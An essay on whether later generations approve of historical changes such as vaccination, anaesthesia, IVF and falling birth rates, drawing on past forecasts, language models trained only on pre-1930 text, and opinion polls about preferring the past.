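Some of the protesters' fears were reasonable. Vaccinators often took material for one child from the arm of another, which could transmit syphilis. Switching to material from calves solved this problem. But those who said that vaccination gave no protection were wrong. Leicester had rejected compulsory vaccination and preferred to isolate patients and disinfect their homes, but it still used vaccine to contain outbreaks. Glover noted in *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester* (1894) that its officials revaccinated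 nurses, inspectors and the other people in a patient's house. Health workers used a similar approach in the 1970s to eliminate smallpox worldwide.

Parliament relaxed compulsory vaccination in 1898. *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* explains that parents who did not believe vaccination was safe or effective could now avoid the fines by obtaining a certificate of conscientious objection. They had to satisfy a magistrate first. A bill of 1907 replaced the hearing with a written declaration that cost about a shilling. *The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907) attacked the change as a threat to public safety. Compulsory vaccination ended in 1948.

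Later generations overwhelmingly approve of the defeat of smallpox, but that does not mean they approve of fining parents who refused the vaccine. The British state gradually stopped forcing parents to vaccinate their children, and most people came to accept the vaccine anyway. The case gives little support to the idea that people will be grateful afterwards for a change imposed on them.

Vaccination also became harder to defend as it succeeded, because fewer parents had seen smallpox. *An 'arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination'* describes the Jenner Society, which doctors and local dignitaries founded during a smallpox epidemic in Gloucester in 1896. Its prospectus complained of "growing forgetfulness" of Jenner's discovery.

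### Anaesthesia

Opposition to anaesthesia faded much faster. Surgeons in Boston demonstrated ether in October 1846, and James Young Simpson, a professor of midwifery in Edinburgh, began using chloroform in childbirth in November 1847. Some doctors argued that patients were better off feeling pain. *The Miracle of Anæsthesia* lists eminent names among them, including the French physiologist François Magendie and the Scottish surgeon James Syme. Others predicted that chloroform would kill many patients and drive the rest insane. Religious opponents argued that, according to Scripture, people should endure pain. According to *Religion and Chloroform*, Simpson replied that God put Adam into a deep sleep before removing his rib.

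By 1849 Simpson had published letters from doctors who used chloroform routinely. One doctor, quoted in *Anesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, Etc*, reported that all his patients wanted it for any later birth. Doctors who wrote to Simpson, a promoter of the drug, are not a fair sample, but a woman who had been through labour with and without chloroform could judge the difference for herself. Queen Victoria took it for the birth of her eighth child in 1853. According to *Scotch Physicians and Surgeons*, the warnings against chloroform persuaded only one or two people to refuse it, and only for a time.

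The warnings that chloroform was dangerous were partly right, although the same account calls them unfounded. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy girl of 15, died under chloroform while having a toenail removed, and many more deaths followed. Doctors responded over time with better dosing and safer drugs. The prediction of widespread insanity was wrong. Religious opposition may never have been strong. In a 1983 article the historian A. D. Farr found very little evidence of it at the time, and suggested that the legend grew from a pamphlet Simpson wrote because he expected attacks.

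Anaesthesia was easy to approve of in hindsight because the benefit was immediate, the patients who took the risk also got the pain relief, and hardly anyone had to change their values to want it.

### IVF

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means creating an embryo outside the body and then placing it in the womb. According to the science writer Robin Marantz Henig, a 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans believed making babies this way was against God's will. In 1974, Congress stopped federal funding for clinical research on embryos, including IVF (Medical Xpress, 2017).

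The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults by telephone less than two weeks later. Kiefer reports in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* that 93% had heard of the birth, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it. When Gallup asked whether they would use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, 53% said yes and 36% said no.

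Opinion on IVF appears to have reversed within a decade, but the polls used different questions. In 1978 Gallup included a reason in each answer, so people could oppose IVF because it was "not natural" or favour it because it would help couples who could not have children. That wording invited sympathy, and nobody had asked Americans the same question in 1969. The first IVF birth probably also changed some minds, since doctors had been arguing about whether IVF could produce a normal baby.

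Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. The annual survey had not covered IVF before, so again there is no exact comparison with 1978. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001.

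Evidence dispelled the fear that IVF babies would be unhealthy. The objection that IVF was unnatural mostly faded, though nobody had disproved it. Many people still object that clinics destroy human embryos. In a 2024 Gallup poll, 49% of Americans called destroying frozen embryos created through IVF moral, and 43% disagreed. Many Americans evidently approve of IVF but object to this common part of it.

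### How much of the fall in deaths did medicine cause?

People who approve of modern medicine often assume it is the reason people now live so much longer. Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine in Birmingham, challenged this belief in a series of works that ended with *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976). He used the causes of death recorded in England and Wales from the mid-nineteenth century onward to work out how much the decline of each disease had contributed to the fall in mortality, then checked when doctors first had an effective treatment or vaccine for it.

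Tuberculosis accounted for nearly half of the decline in mortality in the second half of the nineteenth century, but streptomycin, the first drug to cure it, did not reach British patients until 1947, after most of the fall had taken place. Smallpox, the main disease that medicine had prevented, accounted for only about a twentieth of the decline in that half-century. McKeown also thought that sanitation explained only part of the fall, because sewers do not stop airborne diseases. He concluded by elimination that better food was the main cause.

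Critics have mostly attacked this last step. Because the other explanations seemed too weak, McKeown inferred that people with better diets survived longer, but he did not show it. In 1988 the historian Simon Szreter argued that doctors had often confused tuberculosis with other lung diseases, and that deaths from bronchitis had risen while those from tuberculosis fell. If he was right, airborne diseases explained less of the decline in deaths, which left a larger role for local governments that cleaned up water and housing.

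McKeown's figures also begin half a century after vaccination started reducing smallpox. If smallpox caused 95 of every 1,000 deaths in the late eighteenth century, they leave out a large fall in deaths from the disease. Medicine had a much clearer effect from the 1930s. In England and Wales, about 40 mothers died for every 10,000 births until the mid-1930s. By 1950, after drugs against infection and safer blood transfusion had arrived, the figure was below ten.

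McKeown was probably right that hospitals and doctors' treatments had little to do with the nineteenth-century decline in mortality, even if he was wrong that food was the main reason. People today who say they are glad to have modern medicine may be thinking of antibiotics, clean water or living to 80. These gains had different causes, and a policy that slowed one would not necessarily have slowed the others.

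### Why did families become smaller?

Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. In the standard account, deaths fall first, especially among children. Births continue at the old rate for a while, so the population grows quickly. Growth slows once couples begin to have fewer children. Catholic World Report, in a review of a recent book on population, says the world's population surged after 1800 because fewer children died, not because women had more children.

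England fits this outline only roughly, because births rose at first, and that rise contributed more to early population growth than the fall in deaths did. Sweden fits the outline more closely. According to Economics Observatory, countries that began the transition recently have tended to complete it much faster, and many have reached low birth rates while still fairly poor.

The number of births that keeps a population stable itself depends on how many children survive. Without migration, and if death rates stay the same, it is

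replacement fertility = 1 / (g × s)

where g is the share of babies who are girls and s is the share of girls who live long enough to have children of their own. About 48.8% of babies are girls. If only 60% of girls survive, women need to have 3.4 children on average to replace themselves and their partners. If 98% survive, they need only 2.1. A couple in 1750 who had five children might have seen three grow up, so the number of children whom parents raised to adulthood fell by less than the number of births.

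This arithmetic is the basis of one explanation for smaller families, that parents who could expect their children to live no longer needed to have so many. The timing in England fits this explanation poorly. Births began to decline more than twenty years before 1900, but infant mortality barely fell until then, although deaths among older children did fall earlier.

A second explanation is the cost of schooling. In economists Gary Becker and Gregg Lewis's 1973 model, parents choose how many children to have (n) and how much education and care to give each one (q). If p is the price of a unit of education and care, the total cost is p × n × q, and one more child costs p × q. When jobs begin to reward schooling, parents raise q, which makes each additional child more expensive. Having fewer children makes it cheaper to raise q for all of them. Better-paid work for women could have a similar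 effect, because a mother who stays at home gives up more income.

These explanations hold only if couples already saw family size as a choice. The demographer Ansley Coale argued in 1973 that births fall only when couples find it acceptable to limit their families, stand to gain from doing so, and know how. Whether they find it acceptable depends on social norms, and an unusual court case in London offers a way to test how much those norms mattered.

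### The trial of 1877

In 1877 the secularist campaigners Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant republished *The Fruits of Philosophy*, a book on birth control by the American doctor Charles Knowlton. It had been on sale in England since 1834 with little attention until the authorities prosecuted a bookseller and a publisher over a new edition. Bradlaugh and Besant wanted a trial, so they told the police when and where they would sell theirs. They charged sixpence, which working people could afford, and sold 500 copies in the first twenty minutes, according to the National Secular Society's *The Fruits of Philosophy trial*.

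The prosecutor told the court that preventing conception was "contrary both to the law of God and the law of man". The jury convicted the pair of publishing a book likely to corrupt public morals, but the two escaped prison on a technicality the following year. By then, newspapers throughout the country had reported arguments about family size that they had previously refused to print.

The birth rate in England and Wales began to fall sharply in the same year. It fell in every region, in both town and country. Schooling and wages differed from place to place, so they do not easily explain such a widespread fall. Beach and Hanlon (2021), in *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, asked whether a change in norms could explain it.

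Beach and Hanlon began with people of British descent living abroad. In Canada, English and French speakers lived in the same counties under the same laws, but the English-language papers covered the trial and the French-language ones apparently did not. Beach and Hanlon worked out when children were born from their ages in the census. Their estimates imply that, after 1877, births in a county of entirely British origin would have fallen by 12 to 13% relative to a county of entirely French origin. When they compared women within the same county, the relative fall was about 4%. They found similar patterns among the married daughters of British immigrants in the United States and, with weaker data, among British settlers in South Africa.

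These comparisons point to culture but not to the trial itself. To test the trial's effect, Beach and Hanlon compared 98 districts of England and Wales outside London. In some, a new newspaper had opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to report the trial. In the others, a newspaper opened between 1878 and 1880, too late for most of the coverage. The exact year a newspaper opened depended largely on chance, so the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

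Before the trial, birth rates in both groups followed similar trends. In the five years afterwards, each extra newspaper that had opened in time for the trial was associated with 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age, after allowing for differences in religion, literacy, industry and marriage. The national rate was around 150 per 1,000, so the difference was a little under 2%. When Beach and Hanlon repeated the test with other years in place of 1877, they found a clear difference only for years right around the trial.

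Contraceptive methods changed little, and newspapers did not describe them, so the trial seems mainly to have persuaded couples that they had a right to choose. At most 30 to 40% of the effect came from later marriage, and the rest came from decisions within marriage.

Good evidence shows that reporting of the trial reduced births, but the evidence that the trial caused most of the national decline is weaker. The study compares districts with more and less coverage, so it cannot show what would have happened in England without the trial. Beach and Hanlon accept that some other event might have had the same result soon afterwards, and that economic pressure had already given couples strong reasons to want fewer children.

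The people who lived through the shift to smaller families also made it happen. They had grown up with norms against limiting families, and many dropped those norms within a few years. Their choices therefore count in favour of the change, whereas a child's move to a Manchester slum does not count in favour of industrial towns. But a couple who chose to have three children was not choosing a country where the average would eventually fall below two.

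### Is the verdict on smaller families changing?

For much of the twentieth century, many people saw falling birth rates as plainly good. Women spent less of their lives pregnant, parents could do more for each child, and books such as Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) made population growth seem like a threat. Many governments now worry about population decline instead.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the global average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. It projects, according to IISD's summary, that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. More than half of all countries already average fewer than 2.1 births per woman.

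Other researchers expect an earlier peak. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, describes a paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put it in 2056. They believe that humanity is already having too few children to replace itself, partly because they think the familiar replacement figure of 2.1 is too low for the world as a whole. In a summary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, Fernández-Villaverde explains that sex-selective abortion and the deaths of young women raise the global figure to about 2.2. If 48% of babies were girls and 95% of them survived to have children, the formula above would give almost exactly that number. The UN's fertility estimate is only just above 2.2, so a small error in the birth data would be enough to hide a rate below replacement.

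It matters more whether low birth rates will last. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) distinguishes between the births in a given year and the number of children women have over their lives. The yearly figure can fall when women postpone having children and recover when they catch up. Postponement doesn't distort the lifetime figure, and in countries where that figure has become low, it has not risen again. If women averaged 1.6 children and needed 2.1 to replace the population, each generation would be about 24% smaller than the last, and after five generations there would be roughly a quarter as many births.

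In *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso (2025) argue that population decline would be bad for those who remain and for humanity's prospects. They reject the idea that fewer people would automatically mean a better life or a healthier planet, and stress that progress depends on people. Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* (2025) treats the book as part of a wave of calls for more births, at a time when the Trump administration was considering medals for motherhood. In *Making the Case for People*, Oppenheimer (2025) finds Spears and Geruso's position quite different from most such calls. The two economists defend people's freedom to choose the size of their families.

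If couples freely choose small families and the population shrinks as a result, anyone who wants a stable population has to hope that people will choose differently. A government can make parenthood easier, but most couples may still want fewer than two children.

In 2025 UNFPA, the UN's agency for reproductive health, surveyed about 14,000 people in 14 countries. Around one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted (UNFPA, *The fertility fallacy*, 2025). Most of these expected to have fewer, but some expected to have more, including more than one in ten people in Nigeria. Among respondents over 50, 40% said they had not had the number they wanted (UNFPA, 2025). The most common reason for having fewer was money, cited by 39% of respondents (UN News, 2025).

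This weakens the claim that today's low birth rates simply reflect what people want, but it does not show that births would return to replacement level if everyone had the number of children they wanted. People who say they want three children may not be considering what they would give up for the third, and the survey groups those who had more children than they wanted with those who had fewer. Population Connection's *The "real fertility crisis"?* objects that coverage of the survey neglected a more serious problem. One in three adults surveyed had experienced an unintended pregnancy, themselves or through a partner, and nearly one in five had felt pressure to have a child they did not want.

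Adair Turner, a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, sees low fertility as a normal result of prosperity and freedom. His *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025) argues that high birth rates often hold back investment in schools and keep families poor, and that low birth rates need not lead to stagnation. The demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz go further in a 2026 commentary described by IIASA, the research institute where they work. They reject replacement fertility as an ideal because a stable population is not necessarily prosperous. A society with fewer children can spend more on educating each one, and better-educated workers may make up for their smaller number. They recommend that governments reform pensions and invest in education instead of pursuing a birth target.

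This reply is more persuasive for a slow decline than for a fast one. Better education can compensate for a workforce that shrinks a little each generation, but probably only up to a point if births halve every thirty years. Spears and Geruso are also asking about centuries, a much longer period than the decades that pension reform deals with.

Neither side wants to return to the conditions of 1850, when women had little control over how many children they bore. They disagree about whether a change that was good at first can go too far. People can judge the disappearance of smallpox as a finished event, but births are still falling, so approval of the decline so far does not settle whether people will approve of where it leads. People who welcomed the global decline in 1990 were judging a world that still averaged more than three births per woman, so their approval is poor evidence about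 a world that averages fewer than two.

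## Could people at the time have judged the outcome?

The argument from past transformations assumes that people alive when the changes began could not judge the outcome. That could be true in several ways. People may not know what is coming (a *failure of prediction*). A villager in 1750 had no idea that there would be railways. They may have an accurate description of the future but be unable to tell what living in it would be like (a *failure of imagination*). Or they may understand the future well enough but *reject* it because of values that later generations have dropped.

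If people only failed to predict a change, we learn nothing about the limits of their values. The villager already knew that cheap food and fast travel were desirable, and just didn't know they were coming. Failures of imagination and rejection do concern those limits. People who can't imagine a new world can't clearly judge it by their values, and those who reject it make a judgment that their descendants overturn. Rejection is not strictly an inability to judge, but Hanson's claim that people would have voted against most of the changes depends on it.

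### Five long-range forecasts

A few writers tried to describe the distant future. They were unusually well educated, and we tend to remember the ones who predicted well, so their forecasts show what someone could foresee rather than what most people expected.

In *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, the last chapter of a book published in 1795, after his death, the French mathematician Condorcet predicted that farmers would grow more food on less land and that machines would make better goods with less labour. He also predicted that funds built from pooled savings would support the old, widows and orphans, that women would have equal rights, and that medicine would end contagious disease. Much of this has happened in rich countries, although infectious diseases persist.

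Condorcet also expected the average lifespan to increase indefinitely, which he said could mean either that it would keep rising towards a limit it never reached or that it would eventually exceed any given number of years. He said that nobody yet knew which.

He was badly wrong about politics. He thought nations would give up war, and tyrants and priests would survive only in history books and on the stage. He believed Europeans in Africa and Asia would turn from oppressors into liberators. He also expected some peoples there to dwindle and perhaps vanish as Europeans spread, and he did not treat this as an objection to his picture of progress. A modern reader who shares his hopes for women would find that passage appalling.

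In 1798 the English clergyman Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that population always tends to outgrow the food supply. He believed this had caused periodic misery throughout history and always would, unless human bodies changed. From the 1870s, English couples began to have fewer children while food became more plentiful, which proved him wrong.

Malthus had considered something like this and rejected it. Condorcet had written that once superstition no longer distorted morality, people would feel a duty to give their children happiness and not merely existence. Malthus claimed not to understand the passage, but took it to hint at promiscuity or something equally "unnatural". He replied that most people would think such a remedy destroyed virtue, but he did not argue that it would fail to reduce births. This is the clearest case of rejection among the five forecasts,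 because Malthus saw roughly how people might escape the trap and objected on moral grounds.

Malthus was more cautious about lifespans, calling it a fallacy to infer unlimited progress from a partial improvement whose limit nobody can determine. Life expectancy in England has more than doubled since then, but this does not show that it can rise without limit.

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made his forecast in 1830, while reviewing a book by Robert Southey, a poet who thought manufacturing was ruining England. Macaulay imagined Britain and Ireland in 1930 with fifty million people, better fed and housed than the English of his time, and with machines built on undiscovered principles in every house. He insisted that he was not prophesying, but parts of his picture were close. About 49 million people lived in the two islands by 1930, and many owned a radio. He was wrong that crops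 would grow to the top of Ben Nevis, Britain's highest mountain, and that people would travel only by steam.

Macaulay also imagined someone telling Parliament in 1720 that by 1830 London would be twice as large, the death rate would have halved and coaches would reach York in 24 hours. He thought members would have found this about as believable as *Gulliver's Travels*. This would have been only a failure of prediction, since they had no objection to living longer or getting to York sooner. Macaulay thought that people generally see that life has improved up to their own time, but hardly anyone expects it to improve further.

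In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, the philosopher and economist Mill doubted that machines had yet made anyone's daily work lighter. This was a fair description of many workers' lives, given how much the working year had lengthened by 1830. Mill expected machines to transform human life eventually, but only once institutions were just and people deliberately limited population growth. The second condition proved too strict, because British wages were growing well before births began their decisive fall.

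Mill also thought that the most advanced countries no longer needed much more production, only a fairer distribution of it. Britain was then very poor by today's standards. Mill could not have known what a much larger income would buy, even if he had seen a forecast of that income. But many people still share some of his worries, including his dread of a world in which farmers had ploughed up every wild meadow and nobody could be alone.

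The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. That requires growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. British income per head has already more than quadrupled, despite the Second World War.

Keynes also suggested that people might work only fifteen hours a week. Full-time workers still work more than twice that, but his forecast looks better over a whole lifetime. AIER, an American economic research institute, calculates that someone who sleeps eight hours a night and works fifteen hours a week has 97 free hours a week. British workers had about 65.5 around 1930, so Keynes was in effect predicting a 48% rise. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, found that expected lifetime hours of leisure and work at home rose by 58% between 1931 and 2011. People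 took much of the extra time as retirement, which few workers in 1930 lived to enjoy.

Keynes predicted future incomes roughly correctly but could not tell whether people would like the result. He wrote that he thought of the adjustment with "dread", and feared something like a general nervous breakdown once people no longer had to struggle for a living. He had to guess how ordinary people would feel from a small and unusual group who already lived that way, the idle rich and well-off wives with too little to do.

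Keynes's dread of how people would adjust to more leisure now looks overdone. According to Crafts, leisure in retirement contributes to the high life satisfaction of older people. But retired people have usually had a working life first, so we can't infer from their contentment how a thirty-year-old would cope with a fifteen-hour week. Keynes also expected people to come to see the love of money as a kind of illness, and there is little sign of that.

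### Which gains did people already want?

Macaulay and Southey disagreed about most things, but both counted disease as an evil. Macaulay called death records the most decisive test of a society's physical well-being. Southey accepted that medicine had improved but said that illness had increased even faster. Both men could see, with the values they already had, that it would be better if fewer children died, and so could the parents who had their children inoculated in the 1720s.

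Condorcet, Malthus and Mill all wanted the poor to live better, but they disagreed about how to achieve this. An accurate forecast of gains such as higher incomes would have given people in 1800 most of what they needed to judge the outcome. They would still have had to decide whether the gains were worth the suffering in Manchester along the way, but they could have understood that trade-off too.

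People at the time might have objected to other changes. Condorcet welcomed the decline of religion, but a devout American of 1800 might have thought that no amount of wealth or medicine could make up for it. Attitudes to family roles took even longer to change. In the late 1930s, about four in five Americans told Gallup they disapproved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. Some may have worried about competition for scarce jobs during the Depression, but many evidently thought that a wife's place was at home, and would have seen today's two-earner families as a loss.

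These changes came together. Someone in 1750 who wanted fewer child deaths might still have rejected all of them after learning that churches would empty. Nobody could have told them which changes depended on which (antibiotics, for example, work equally well in religious countries), and this is partly why it is hard to say how many people would have refused.

The claim that people at the time could not judge the outcome is weakest for the gains that people now praise most often. In 1750, a society in which almost every child survives would have been very unfamiliar, but almost any parent could have said that it would be better. An outcome can therefore be very unfamiliar and still easy to judge, and a distance penalty measures only how unfamiliar it is.

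### Were the critics right?

In 2025 the blogger algon33 argued in *the doomers were right*, a post on LessWrong, that many past fears about technology came true. The post was a reply to critics of AI safety, who often list earlier technologies that they say people feared for no good reason. Their examples include Socrates's belief that books would weaken memory and the alarm over coffee. According to the post, television and the internet did destroy people's ability to read complex works, and the old suspicion of coffee shops had some basis.

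England's coffee houses show how a correct warning can come to look silly. In 1675 Charles II ordered them to close because he believed that customers were spreading malicious talk about his government. He was probably right about the talk, but most people today don't think a king should be able to close coffee houses because of it.

One explanation is that new technologies also change what people care about. Someone who has always had books does not miss being able to recite an epic from memory. If so, the critics were right about the facts, and seem foolish only because later generations no longer hold the values that made those facts alarming. Malthus's objection to birth control fits this explanation well.

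However, a list of warnings that came true can't show how often warnings come true. Chloroform did not drive most patients insane, and vaccination did protect people from smallpox. The claim about reading is very strong, since plenty of people with televisions still read difficult books. People also don't always come to approve of what they grew up with. Several generations have lived with nuclear weapons, and many people still wish nobody had invented them.

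The post's main point holds despite these objections. If a critic predicted a specific loss, and the loss occurred but people merely stopped minding it, showing that the world did not end does not refute the critic. People's later approval does not prove that the critic failed to understand what was coming. Whether that approval should count for less in such cases is a separate question.

### Models trained only on old text

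Nobody can ask a Victorian what they think of the modern world. Historians can't put new questions to an archive, and people who remember an earlier period also know what happened next. An ordinary chatbot asked to answer as if it were 1930 may still use what it has learned about later events. Researchers have therefore begun to train language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, only on text written before a chosen date.

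Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, is one of the largest of these models. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that Talkie's makers used conventional software to turn scanned pages into text because newer AI tools can insert modern facts.

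Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a smaller model called TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Developers usually use modern examples to teach a model to answer questions, so the team took particular care with this stage. Each example answer could use only words from a particular old document, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

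To check that the model's knowledge really stopped in 1913, they gave it descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how much each one surprised it:

surprise = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text

Here P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the description. Surprise was higher for later events in the historical models, but stayed fairly flat across the centuries in a modern model. However, it is difficult to keep later information out of a historical model's training data. For example, libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to old books. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie can correctly name the American president in 1936.

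A model that has no information about later events may still represent the past badly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 texts, covering the years 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. One asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu, writing in 1922, might have assessed Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay's memorandum on the subject. A British colonial report of 1882 gave Macaulay much of the credit. A model that offered "the view of the time" would have to choose between these accounts.

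Talkie did best when Underwood and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the authentic answer with the probability it gave to false ones. It answered 39.5% of the questions about missing words or sentences correctly, against 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size. When models had to write their own answers, commercial models did better than historical ones, but no model was fully convincing. Models that reason before answering could usually detect that their own attempts were weak.

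### What the Time Machine study measured

Yakura and colleagues used Talkie in an experiment on 240 people in Britain and the United States. They preregistered the experiment by recording their plan before collecting the data. They targeted the "illusion of moral decline", the common belief that people used to be kinder and more honest. Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being good, and how well those people lived up to their values. The researchers then randomly assigned 121 participants to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern model.

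After a short chat, participants tried to guess how their model would judge four situations, such as a wife taking a job her family didn't need. They had up to three attempts at each and saw a score every time. They then chatted freely with the model and repeated the ratings. The researchers subtracted the rating for the past from the rating for today, so a negative difference meant a participant saw moral decline. In the table, a positive change means this belief weakened.

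| Measure | Talkie group | GPT-5.5 group | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score for people's values, compared with 100 years ago | +0.87 | +0.08 | 0.56 |
| Change in score for living up to those values | +0.82 | +0.21 | 0.39 |
| New insight from the conversation, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.15 | 3.43 | 0.41 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores, and researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect. The Talkie group's score for values rose from −0.80 to 0.07, so on average the belief in moral decline disappeared. This happened because participants lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while their rating of people today hardly changed.

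The study gives good evidence that talking to such a model can change what people believe about the past, at least for a few minutes. The model's age may not have caused the change. Talkie also writes differently from GPT-5.5 and is less capable, and participants knew that they were talking to a model from 1930. Many asked it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, topics on which they would expect old text to shock them.

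The argument from past transformations needs evidence about what people in 1930 would have thought of the present. Yakura and colleagues say that their model does not show what people in 1930 believed. They compared its moral verdicts with old Gallup polls, and the majority view matched on five of eight questions. Coin tosses would match on five or more questions over a third of the time. The polls were also taken after the model's training text was written, so even a perfect match would not have proved that the model reflected opinion before 1930.

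Surviving text is an incomplete record of opinion because factory hands and farm labourers published far less than clergymen and lawyers, and people don't always print what they think. A model's answers also vary between attempts. The researchers asked Talkie each question 25 times and generally used its most common verdict, but it gave opposing verdicts on spanking and on euthanasia.

Asking the model about the future would be harder still. Someone would first have to describe the present to it, and a description that began with antibiotics would probably get a more favorable answer than one that began with empty churches. Researchers couldn't check the answers, because there is no record of people from 1930 judging an accurate account of our world. Even a perfect copy of a person from 1930 would have Keynes's difficulty of knowing the facts without having lived with them.

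Yakura and colleagues suggest a stricter test of such models: training one on a person's writing up to a certain year, then comparing its answers with what that person wrote afterwards. This could show whether the model captures how someone's opinions develop. But the person would have written the later texts after living through the change, so they wouldn't show what that person would have said if asked beforehand.

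## Do later generations approve, and of which changes?

Pollsters often ask people to compare the present with the past, and the results look contradictory. Most Americans praise particular inventions, yet more of them would choose to live in the past than in the present. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the questions, which measure different things and hardly ever mention industrialisation.

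### Would people rather live in the past?

In summer 2025, Pew Research Center asked 9,916 US adults when they would live if they could choose. *Far more Americans say they’d like to live in the past* reports that 45% chose the past, 40% the present and 14% the future. This seems to count against the claim that people are glad of the modern world.

However, most people who chose the past chose a time less than 50 years ago (25% of all respondents), when they would still have had antibiotics, a refrigerator and probably a car. Another 20% of respondents chose a time 50 or more years ago, which could mean 1965 or 1765. The poll therefore can't show how many people would give up industry and modern medicine, but the share is probably well below a fifth. The wording may also have encouraged daydreaming, because the questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 175*, introduces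 the question with "Some people wish they lived at a different period in time."

Young people seem to be nostalgic for an even more recent past. YPulse's *Nearly half of Gen Z adults would choose to live in* (2026) describes an NBC News poll in which a third of Americans aged 18 to 29 chose a time within the last 50 years, and 14% chose an earlier one. TechRadar's *Too many subscriptions, worse products, AI, 'hurtful' algorithms, 'spy' devices* names discontent with current technology as a major reason. Wanting to return to 1998 to escape smartphones doesn't imply disapproval of older technologies such as steam power.

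Ipsos' *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025) asked 23,772 adults in 30 countries whether they would rather have been born in 1975 or 2025. On average, 44% chose 1975 and 24% chose 2025. But a person born in 1975 has had the internet for most of their adult life, whereas the future of a baby born in 2025 is unknown. Some respondents may have chosen 1975 just because they knew the first 50 years of that life had turned out tolerably.

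Ipsos also asked about separate parts of life. Healthcare did best, as 52% said it is better now and 24% said it was better in 1975. The environment did worst, as 18% said it is better now and 61% said it was better in 1975, although Ipsos points out that cars ran on leaded petrol in 1975. Respondents may have been thinking of the climate and wildlife rather than the air in their streets.

### Is life better than it was fifty years ago?

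Asking whether life has improved doesn't require people to imagine time travel, but the answers still depend on the wording. In Pew Research Center's *2017 Science News & Information Questionnaire*, 39% of Americans said life was better than 50 years earlier "for people like you", 47% said it was worse and 13% said it was about the same. Pew then asked half the sample to name the biggest improvement over that period. Technology came first with 42%, followed by medicine and health with 14%. Another 15% could not name anything, so at least roughly two-thirds of those who thought life had got worse must still have named an improvement.

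In a January 2025 Harris Poll survey for the Archbridge Institute, an American think tank, 57% of 2,086 adults agreed that life in America was generally better than 50 years earlier, a more positive result than Pew's. Respondents could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, but could not say that life was about the same. Among Pew's respondents who did not choose that option, 45% said "better", so its absence explains only part of the gap. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, and the Archbridge question asked about the whole country, not "people like you". Because the surveys were also eight years apart, it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered.

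People are more likely to say life has improved when they compare their own life with their family's past than when they judge the whole country. In Pew Research Center's *1999 Millennium Survey*, 63% of Americans said their life was better than their family's had been in the 1950s, and 12% said it was worse. Of the same people, 44% said life in the United States as a whole had got better since the 1950s, and 30% said it had got worse. People know their own family's history fairly well but have to judge the nation partly from the news.

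Current events also affect the answers. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide, people divided on whether life today is better* (2017) covers nearly 43,000 people in 38 countries. In Vietnam, 88% said life was better than 50 years earlier, while in Venezuela, 72% said it was worse. Across countries, the correlation between these answers and satisfaction with the current economy was 0.68 (1 would be a perfect match). Venezuelans were living through an economic collapse, so their answers are weak evidence about how 50 years of technology had affected their lives.

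South Korea is the most useful case because it industrialised within living memory, mainly from the 1960s. It was the only country in the Ipsos survey where more people would rather have been born in 2025 (44%) than in 1975 (19%). In the 2017 survey, 73% of South Koreans aged 50 or over, who remembered the poverty and the hard factory years, said life had improved, compared with 59% of those under 30, who grew up afterwards.

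People who live through a transformation can therefore approve of it if its benefits arrive soon enough. They came quickly in South Korea, which could import vaccines and machines already developed elsewhere. The Korean answers also reflect recovery from war and the end of dictatorship, and they exclude people who died young in the factory years.

### How nostalgia affects the answers

In the 1999 survey, 69% of those who thought American life had got worse gave reasons that Pew classed as moral breakdown, mostly crime. The belief that people used to behave better, which the experiment with Talkie weakened, is old and widespread. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 questions about moral change that pollsters had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said morality had declined.

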